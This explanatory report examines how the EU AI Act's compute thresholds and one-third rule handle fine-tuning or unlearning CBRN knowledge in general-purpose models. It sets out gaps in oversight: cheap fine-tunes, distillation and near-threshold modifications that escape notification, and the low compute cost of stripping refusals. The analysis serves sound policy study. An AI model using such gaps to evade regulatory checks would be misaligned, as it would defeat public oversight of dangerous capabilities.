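# Can fine-tuning move an AI model into or out of the EU's systemic-risk category? The case of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge

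## How the AI Act decides which models carry systemic risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Companies that place such models on the EU market must document them and have a copyright policy. If a model is classed as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the company must also test it for severe dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

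Whether a model belongs to the systemic-risk category depends on what it can do, and the main proxy for that is the amount of computation used to train it. But a finished model can be trained further, which can change one ability while leaving the rest largely the same. A company could take a model outside the category and train it further on biology until it is better at tasks that matter for biological weapons. Or the provider of a very large model could remove its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. No article of the Act specifically addresses whether the first model would enter the category or the second would leave it. The answers depend on the Act's definitions, its classification rules, and how the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, interprets both.

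### The definitions

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online edition of the Act, defines the key terms. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that shows significant generality, is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition applies however a company distributes the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

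The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the rules, provide one. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is about the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on a large amount of data. The criterion is only indicative. A model that meets it is still not general-purpose if it can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a smaller model is general-purpose if it proves widely capable. A chatbot model with some extra training in biology will normally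 remain general-purpose, since it can still do everything else.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard is relative, and the European Commission expects it to shift as models improve and risks change. A model could therefore remain as dangerous as it was at release but no longer be among the most advanced, because newer models had overtaken it.

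Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

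A model that helped people make a biological weapon would easily meet the definition's requirement of harm, but the risk must also come from high-impact capabilities. Under Article 3(64), capabilities are high-impact only if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a mid-sized model that is mediocre at everything except work with pathogens poses a grave risk but not a systemic one. "Capabilities" could mean a model's abilities taken together, in which case one dangerous skill changes little, or it could cover a single ability in which the model equals the best. Much of the disagreement over fine-tuning stems from this ambiguity.

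The European Commission has at times treated this link less strictly. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, accepts that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks. Its examples of how this could happen are reach, scalability and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or work through many steps), but they do not include specialisation in a dangerous field.

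### Two routes into the category

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two conditions, either of which places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category. The first, in Article 51(1)(a), is that the model has high-impact capabilities, as shown by appropriate technical tools and methods, including indicators and benchmarks. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, unless the provider shows otherwise. This threshold is a hundred times the indicative figure for a general-purpose model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, so a model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

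The presumption places a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in the category by default, but it does not exclude models trained with less. A smaller model whose capabilities matched the frontier would also satisfy Article 51(1)(a), though this would be hard to show. When the Commission issued the Guidelines, it had not yet specified the tools and methods for measuring high-impact capabilities. It can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under powers in the Act.

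Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, thresholds and benchmarks should predict well how general a model is, what it can do and what systemic risk it carries. Extra training on biology does not increase generality, the first of these.

The other route into the systemic-risk category is Article 51(1)(b), under which the Commission may decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those in point (a). It may do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement of the Act. Because the provision includes "impact", the Commission can look beyond a comparison of abilities. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. The table below paraphrases all seven criteria and indicates whether a small fine-tune on CBRN material would change each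 one.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Effect of a small CBRN fine-tune |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Little or none |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Hardly any on size; arguable on quality |
| (c) Training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time or energy | Hardly any |
| (d) Types of input and output, including the state of the art for each type; biological sequences are an example | None, unless the model learns to handle a new kind of data |
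| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the number of tasks it can do without more training, its ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Possible, if the Commission counts CBRN tests |
| (f) Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the Union | None |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | None |

None of the seven criteria mentions CBRN. Criterion (d) comes closest because it mentions biological sequences, but it concerns the kind of data a model handles, such as strings of DNA or protein, rather than weapons. Criterion (e) is a more promising basis for the Commission to act on a CBRN fine-tune, because an evaluation of capabilities could well include tests of weapons-related knowledge, although the examples it lists concern breadth, autonomy and scale. Two of the seven criteria concern users, which Röttger,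 Hovy and colleagues cover separately in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), written for the Commission's research centre.

Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion has to decide the outcome. The Commission could give heavy weight to an alarming CBRN result in a small model. It could also still classify a very large model as carrying systemic risk after the provider had removed its CBRN knowledge, because the model would keep its parameters, its users, its other capabilities and nearly all its training compute.

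### Classification is not the same as designation

The difference between "classification" and "designation" matters in these cases, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Classification is a model's status of being in the systemic-risk category, by whichever route it got there. Designation is a decision by the Commission about a particular model.

A model that has high-impact capabilities is in the category from the moment it has them. The Commission need not decide anything, and the provider's duties begin at once. Designation comes into play in two situations, which the European Commission keeps apart:

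- Under Article 52(4), the Commission finds that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Here the decision creates the status, and the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider.
- Under Article 52(1), a provider should have notified the Commission of its model and failed to do so. Here the model was in the category already. The duties date from the moment it met the condition, and the provider may face a fine as well.

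If the extra training gave the company's biology model high-impact capabilities, the duties have applied since the day it gained them, even if no one at the company noticed. If the training gave the model only a dangerous speciality that falls short of the definition, the model stays outside the category unless the European Commission designates it. A company that did not build the original model also has to check whether it counts as a provider. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider only when the change uses more than a third of the original training compute.

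### What the status costs a provider

Article 52(1), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires a provider whose model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The two-week period can start before the model exists. Companies plan large training runs and reserve the computers well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run begins and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute use for the whole life of the model. The notification must state the amount of compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider arrived at it.

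Under the Guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify the Commission. The duty applies when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or when a high-impact model is modified using enough compute. An increase in CBRN ability that needs little compute triggers no notification, however large the increase, so the Commission would have to learn of it in some other way.

After notification come the continuing duties of Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces. In outline, the provider must:

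- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties add to the ordinary ones for general-purpose models and last for the model's whole lifecycle. The European Commission notes that providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can already enforce the rules for newer models,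 with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### Where CBRN risks come into the law

The AI Act mentions CBRN weapons in its preamble, but not in Article 51 or the definitions. *Recital 110* lists them among the dangers that international work on AI had already identified, along with offensive hacking, loss of human control and large-scale disinformation. For CBRN, the concern is that models could lower the barriers to entry, including for people who want to develop, acquire or use such weapons.

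Recital 110 also has a passage directly relevant to fine-tuning. It states that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, can arise at any point in its lifecycle, and depend on factors such as access to tools, how the provider releases the model and "the potential to remove guardrails". This wording gives limited support to the view that a small dangerous change should count. A recital helps a court interpret an article, but it creates no duties of its own and cannot override the text of Article 3(65), which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

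CBRN has a firmer place in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet their duties under the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk, lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers models that enable attacks or accidents, including by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain or use a weapon, or by making its effects much worse.

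CBRN ability determines much of what a provider must examine once its model is in the systemic-risk category, but neither the Act nor the Code makes that ability a test for entering it.

### Ways of changing what a model knows

A model's parameters are also called weights. Developers first set them in pre-training, a long and expensive run in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Most of the model's knowledge of biology or chemistry comes from that run. Developers have several ways to alter that knowledge or control its use.

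Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on additional data, usually a far smaller set than the one used in pre-training. As in pre-training, the model produces an output, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. By the rule of thumb above, fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on ten million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the presumption.

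In refusal training, developers teach a model to decline certain requests. They might fine-tune it on harmful questions paired with refusals, or reward it during training for declining. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge intact, so a user who gets round the refusals can still access that knowledge.

In unlearning, which is more ambitious, developers change the weights so that the model no longer has, or at least no longer shows, some body of knowledge. One common approach is to train the model to do badly on the selected material while keeping its performance steady on everything else. It is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, because the model could answer test questions poorly in either case.

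Data filtering happens before pre-training. Software screens the documents and leaves out those on the selected subject, so the model never learns from them. The model may still pick up some of the same knowledge from related material, such as ordinary textbooks. A developer who wanted to filter an existing model's data would have to repeat the expensive pre-training run from the beginning.

### The standing of the Guidelines, and the law in December 2026

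Much of the detail above comes from the Guidelines, which are not binding. The European Commission acknowledges this in their opening pages, noting that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. It says it will nevertheless base its own enforcement on the Guidelines and assess each case on its facts. A provider can argue in court that the Commission has misread Article 51, but until a court agrees, the provider faces a regulator that has published its reading and begun to use its powers. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

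The main change to the Act so far is the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems and banned some uses of AI to create intimate images, but did not change Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which compares the old and new text, shows that the definitions in Article 3(63) to (65) are also unchanged.

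The Omnibus changed the legal treatment of the Code of Practice. The Commission can no longer approve such codes by implementing act and must instead publish an assessment of whether they are adequate. Recital 41 of the Omnibus describes the codes as having limited legal effect and carrying no presumption of conformity, so following the Code does not by itself prove that a provider has complied with the Act. A provider may still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

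The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and no delegated act changing that figure or Annex XIII appears to have been adopted since. The Commission can still adopt one, but it would take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected within three months. Either institution can extend that period by another three months, so providers would have some warning of a new threshold. The Guidelines do not appear to have been revised either, but the AI Office has published answers to frequent questions about general-purpose models, including how compute thresholds relate to systemic risk, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

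## The Commission's view that training compute decides

Recital 97 of the AI Act accepts that people may fine-tune a general-purpose model "into new models", but no article sets out when that happens or who is then responsible for the result. The European Commission's Guidelines fill this gap by comparing the computing power used for a modification with that used for the original model. Unless the modification is very large by this measure, the company that made it does not normally become the provider of a new model. Almost no fine-tuning on CBRN material would use enough computing power to qualify.

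### The one-third rule

The rule concerns downstream modifiers, companies or people who change a model that someone else built and who are not acting on the original provider's behalf. The European Commission starts from the principle that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

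To make the principle easier to apply, the Commission uses compute as an indicator and expects a change to be significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

A modifier may have no way of finding out how much compute the original took. If it cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed amount replaces the one-third calculation:

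- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk category, which is a third of the threshold for the compute presumption;
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not, which is a third of the indicative figure for a general-purpose model.

A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on the ordinary duties of a provider, but only for its own modification. It must document what it changed, summarise the data it added and apply a copyright policy to that data. If the original model was in the systemic-risk category, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

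A modified model cannot inherit systemic-risk status from an original model that lacked it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, using another 5 × 10^23 FLOP on biology. The company becomes a provider because it has used half of the original compute, which is more than one-third. But the total is only 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, far below 10^25, so the compute presumption does not apply. The one-third rule determines who counts as a provider, while Article 51 separately governs whether the model carries systemic risk.

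### A specialist fine-tune in numbers

The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter for each token, which the European Commission gives for large language models of a standard design, can be written as:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Suppose a model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and another company fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of specialist text.

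- Original training: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP
- One third of that: about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^8 ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

The fine-tune's compute falls short of the one-third threshold by a factor of about 50,000. If the modifier could not find out the original model's training compute, the lower fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply, and the fine-tune would still fall short by a factor of almost 14,000.

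The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, in which a company multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, the fine-tune would take roughly 140 chip-hours, and a modification that reached the one-third mark would take about seven million. Fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of added weights use less compute, so they would widen the gap.

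The compute for both the original training and the fine-tuning is proportional to the number of parameters, so that number cancels out when one is divided by the other. A modifier that trains the whole model therefore meets the one-third rule only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original provider did. In this example, a third is 5.2 trillion tokens, far more text than exists on any weapons-related subject.

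The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given dataset takes a hundred times as much compute for a model with 400 billion parameters as for one with four billion. A fixed threshold would cover people who modify large models but not those who make the same change to small ones. The Commission wants to treat models equally whatever their size and to avoid discouraging people from modifying small ones.

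A relative threshold also has a drawback. It rises with the amount of data the original provider used, which is a poor guide to whether someone else's addition is dangerous. Some small models now train on enormous amounts of text. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, so a modifier would need more than 12 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

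### The case for counting compute

The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess the model's dangers. The European Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how systemic risk will change when someone else adds training that uses about a third as much compute as the original run. A new provider therefore has to take over the assessment at that point.

The original provider should therefore have anticipated smaller modifications. A customer fine-tuning a frontier model on virology papers is quite predictable, and the provider could try the same thing before release. On this reading, the law covers dangerous fine-tunes by leaving responsibility with the original provider, which has the staff, equipment and money to test for them.

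The argument works well for models already in the systemic-risk category but is much weaker for a base model outside it, because that model's provider has no duty to assess systemic risk.

A rule based on compute is also more practical for companies that modify models. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson pointed out that many European businesses adapt existing models and never train their own, and said that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" with all the obligations in the Act. If the rule depended on the effects of a modification, each of these companies would have to measure those effects before it knew whether the law applied. For CBRN, a small firm with a customer-service chatbot could have to commission tests of weapons knowledge. Under a compute rule, the firm can do the calculation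 before training begins, using a few numbers it already has.

When drafting the rules, the European Commission considered the alternatives to training compute poor. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft published for comment in April of that year, described benchmarks as too immature to serve as reliable criteria. The Commission was discussing how to tell whether a model is general-purpose, but the same difficulty arises in deciding whether a modification is significant.

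*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes a fuller case that training compute is the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release. Developers can estimate it in advance, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and using it directs regulation towards companies with large budgets. It also tracks general ability. The study reproduces data on 231 language models, in which those trained with more compute generally predicted text better.

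In the same study, Erben and colleagues write that compute predicts average performance across many tasks reasonably well but does not reliably predict performance on a single task. They add that training after the main run can greatly improve particular abilities with comparatively little compute. A CBRN fine-tune is an example of such training, since it improves the model in one narrow area.

They nevertheless support the threshold because they want it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. It need not be perfect for that purpose, since the Commission can still designate a model that falls below it. They would also raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, to stop it from capturing older models that probably carry no systemic risk. The presumption would then no longer cover the 405-billion-parameter model in the example above.

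The most defensible version of the Commission's position is probably that training compute offers an easy, early way to classify models, and that the Commission can designate models the compute test misses. The weakness is that the Commission may not know about those models, since a small fine-tune triggers no duty to notify it.

### Does compute predict how much a model changes?

The one-third rule also assumes that the compute spent on a modification indicates how much the model will change. The Joint Research Centre commissioned a study on this point as well, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. In it, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered compute, cost and quantity of data as possible proxies for a change in behaviour, and concluded that none could be relied on without experiments to establish the relationship.

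They also set out how to run such experiments. Researchers would choose one method of modification, apply it in varying amounts to several models, and measure how much each model's capabilities changed. They would set a threshold only if the amount of modification predicted the amount of change. Adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same compute could have quite different effects depending on whether the model gains or loses CBRN knowledge. The Guidelines cite no experiment of this kind for the figure of one third. The Commission says the threshold is based on an expectation that a modification of that size will bring a significant change.

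Measuring behaviour directly would not necessarily catch a CBRN fine-tune either. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two ways of doing it. One gives each model a score in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences between the original and the modified version:

d = |difference in domain 1| + |difference in domain 2| + |difference in domain 3| + |difference in domain 4|

The other compares the two models' answers question by question on chosen tests, which makes it more sensitive to narrow changes. The researchers prefer the first for deciding whether a model is new, because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. They acknowledge that it would not classify a model as new if the modification only improved it at a few specific tasks.

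This gives the Commission some support. A narrow improvement in one science is a weak reason to call a fine-tuned model a new general-purpose model, with or without a compute threshold. But the Commission's principle also covers a significant change in systemic risk, and a model can become much more dangerous while its broad profile hardly changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention this case, a model fine-tuned to be highly proficient in CBRN knowledge or to forget it. They note that the fine-tuning could affect whether the model counts as one with systemic risk, but leave the question aside.

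### When the original provider makes the change

The one-third rule does not apply to a provider that modifies its own model. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run. Any later work on the model by the provider or on its behalf belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission reasons that developers work in overlapping steps, such as merging or compressing versions, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

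The April draft would have treated a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model if the modification used enough compute. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, identifies as a notable change that, under the final version, later development by the original provider never produces a new model.

Under the lifecycle rule, a provider that trains its own model further on biology still has the same model, however much compute it spends. The new compute is added to the running total, and the presumption applies once that total passes 10^25 FLOP.

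A provider that removes CBRN knowledge by unlearning also keeps the same model. The compute already spent still counts, and unlearning adds slightly to the total because it is itself a form of training. Judged on compute alone, a model that enters the systemic-risk category can therefore leave only if the Commission raises the threshold. Otherwise, the provider would have to argue for exclusion based on the model's capabilities, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason.

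Data filtering, by contrast, requires a new pre-training run, which starts a new lifecycle with its own compute count. That would help a provider only if the new run were much smaller, because a filtered model trained at the same scale as its predecessor would pass 10^25 FLOP again.

It can be hard to tell whether the provider or someone else has modified a model. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, where the customer supplies the data and the weights stay on the provider's computers. The European Commission would decide case by case who made the modification, and it names control over the weights as an important factor. If it concluded that the provider had made the change, a customer's biology fine-tune would fall within the lifecycle of the provider's model.

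### What goes into the total

The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to cumulative compute, which Recital 111 describes as the computation used in activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. The European Commission turns this into a general instruction to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and gives examples.

| Included in the total | Left out |
|---|---|
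| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model's weights | Evaluations and adversarial testing |
| Generating synthetic data (text written by a model) that is not public, including samples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training the weights that a provider merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Training the parent model used in distillation |
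| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Research whose only benefit is what people learn from it |

The first column includes compute used to generate samples that are later discarded. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. Compute used for testing does not count, so a provider can examine its model thoroughly for CBRN risks without moving closer to the threshold.

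Distillation is the most consequential exclusion. A developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of the compute used to train the 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. If that model were the parent, the provider would not count the compute used to train it, but would count the compute used to generate any non-public training text with it. The student could therefore acquire some of the parent's specialist knowledge while staying far below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list distillation and fine-tuning among the loopholes in laws that rely on compute thresholds.

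The Commission also accepts any method of estimating training compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore stand for a true value between about 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold.

### A gap just below the threshold

Under the one-third rule, a company can take a model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold without becoming a provider. Suppose a company starts with a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just outside the presumption, and adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of its own training. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But a third of the original compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the modification is too small to make the company a provider.

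The Commission's counting rules include the compute behind any weights that serve as a starting point, so the modified model appears to meet the condition for the presumption. But the company that modified it is not a provider under the one-third rule, and the original provider's own model never crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whom the presumption would bind. The company would have been a provider if it had been unable to find out or estimate the original compute, because the fallback of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would then have applied, and its modification used 60 times that amount.

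The gap is fairly narrow. It exists only when a modification using a third or less of the original model's training compute carries the model past 10^25 FLOP, which requires a base model trained with more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The European Commission's April draft covered this situation. A modifier would be presumed to provide a model with systemic risk if the original model was outside the category, the combined compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier knew the original model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The draft explained that this condition was needed because the original provider, whose model was outside the category, would not have assessed systemic risk, so no one would have examined the risks of the modified model.

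The final Guidelines do not contain this condition, and the Commission does not appear to have explained why it dropped it. Orrick's comparison notes that the one-third test was kept but does not mention the second condition. The Commission may have wanted a single simple test or thought that designation would be enough, but these are guesses. The concern behind the condition remains, because a base model outside the category still reaches the modifier without any assessment of systemic risk.

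The two versions differ in other ways as well:

| | Draft, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying a model in the systemic-risk category | Modifier becomes a provider above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Modifier becomes a provider above a third of the original compute |
| Modifying a model outside the category | Ordinary duties above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP; systemic-risk duties if the combined total passes 10^25 | Ordinary duties above a third of the original compute; no separate test for the combined total |
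| Provider modifies its own model | Can create a distinct model, if it uses enough compute | Always the same model |
| Force of the compute test for modifiers | Presumption | Indicative criterion |

In nearly every case, the final Guidelines require a larger modification than the draft did before the modifier takes on a provider's duties. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the threshold rose from about 3 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The change is greater for models outside the category. For the model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for ordinary provider duties rose from about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to 3 × 10^24, a thousand times as much.

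Restoring the second condition would make little difference to CBRN fine-tuning. The specialist fine-tune calculated earlier adds 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, so it could push a model over the threshold only if the model was already within 0.0024% of it. The permitted error in the estimates is more than ten thousand times larger than that margin. The condition would have covered large modifications of nearly frontier-sized models, whatever the subject of the modification.

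### How firmly the Commission holds to the rule

The Commission presents the one-third figure as an indicative criterion, so a change could be significant below it or not significant above it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) interprets the Guidelines as allowing factors other than compute to make a change significant. That interpretation fits the text, because the principle refers to generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only an indicator of these. A small fine-tune that sharply increased CBRN risk could in theory satisfy the principle while using compute far below the one-third figure.

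The European Commission is more definite in its published answers to common questions, where it explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. It adds that this high threshold keeps most fine-tuning outside the rules, which it presents as support for innovation. On the same page, it repeats that every case needs its own assessment. A company planning a biology fine-tune could therefore reasonably expect not to become a provider, but it could not be certain.

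The Guidelines also do not specify whether the compute used in successive modifications adds up, as Orrick notes. A company might fine-tune a model four times, using a tenth of the original compute each time. Each step would be below the one-third threshold, but the total would be 40%. Orrick advises companies to keep a running count in case the steps are added together.

In the final version, the European Commission also accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking. It expects the number to grow as companies spend more compute on modifying models. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reported that no publicly available model met even the draft's lower thresholds for modification.

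The draft went further than the Guidelines. In it, the European Commission's AI Office assumed that, as of that date, no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk. The office offered no evidence, and the sentence does not appear in the Guidelines. Whether the assumption was true depends on how much fine-tuning can change a model's dangerous abilities, which can be measured by experiment but not by counting FLOP.

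The Commission describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and says that its approach to modifications may change as technology and the market develop. It has also committed to reviewing the Guidelines when experience, enforcement or a court ruling makes that necessary, and may then amend or withdraw them.

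## The view that a small but dangerous fine-tune should be enough

Critics of the compute test think a company that fine-tunes a model should take on a provider's duties because of the danger it has added, however little computing power it used.

Hacker and Holweg, a legal scholar and a professor of operations management, give the fullest statement of this position in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a journal article published in December 2025. They were responding to the Commission's April 2025 draft, but the final Guidelines kept the one-third figure that they mainly criticised.

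### Why a modifier should have duties at all

Article 25 of the Act sets out when a company that changes someone else's product becomes its provider. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which are finished applications in sensitive fields such as recruitment, but not to models. Recital 109 mentions the fine-tuning of models and limits the provider's duties to the change, but it does not make clear who the provider is. It could refer only to original providers that alter their own models, or it could mean that anyone who alters a model may become a provider.

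Hacker and Holweg favour the broader reading because the original provider often does not know that a customer has fine-tuned its model, and because the recital refers to duties along the value chain, which would make little sense if only one company had any. In their example, an organisation takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. If only original providers have duties, the organisation has none under Article 55, and the original provider is not responsible for training it did not do, so no one would have to assess the result. The same gap would exist if the organisation used papers on pathogens.

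The European Commission also accepts that modifiers can become providers, so the dispute is over how large a change must be. Hacker and Holweg borrow the Act's definition of a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which depends on whether the change affects compliance or the system's purpose rather than on the size of the change. By analogy, they would treat a change to a model as substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, and their examples include "biochemical or even nuclear risks".

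The analogy can be challenged because the legislators confined Article 25 to high-risk systems. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that this suggests the legislators intended to place most duties for general-purpose models on the original providers.

### Three ways to decide which changes count

One of the three approaches Hacker and Holweg compare is risk-based. It would treat every fine-tune as potentially substantial until the company had shown, by thorough testing before release, that the model's risks had not materially changed. They consider this approach the most faithful to the Act's logic but too demanding for many of the companies that fine-tune models.

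The number of companies involved supports that objection. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, report that Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for running and adapting OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. If all such developers had to test for weapons knowledge, most tests would be of harmless models. Williams and colleagues also warn that there may be too few qualified experts to do the tests well.

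The Commission's approach focuses on simplicity and assumes that small changes are insubstantial. Hacker and Holweg accept that this approach is clear and easy to enforce, but they object that it misses dangerous changes that need little compute, and others that need no training, such as connecting a model to a collection of sensitive documents.

Evidence on post-training improvements supports this view. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on techniques that improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning and teaching it to use tools. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training did. The benchmarks did not measure CBRN ability, but the results suggest that a cheap change can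 have a large effect on what a model can do.

Hacker and Holweg's own proposal keeps the compute threshold and adds a check on risk.

### The compute and consequence scanning test

The risk check in Hacker and Holweg's test comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method that engineers use to find weak points in products and processes. A company that modifies a model would proceed as follows:

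1. If the change involved training, the company compares the compute it used with the one-third threshold. Above the threshold, it normally becomes a provider.
2. Whatever the answer, it carries out a consequence scan. It considers everyone the modified model could affect and how the model could cause harm, looking at how severe and how likely each failure would be and how easily someone would detect it.
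3. If the scan reveals a major risk resulting from the change, the company becomes a provider even if it used very little compute.
4. The type of risk determines which duties apply.

Whether a modified model passes the scan depends largely on the data. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial records would usually pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. A model that retrieves documents from an ordinary company archive would pass, but one that retrieves them from a nuclear oversight agency would probably raise major risks. Altering a model's weights to remove its refusals would typically count as a substantial change, even though it takes little compute.

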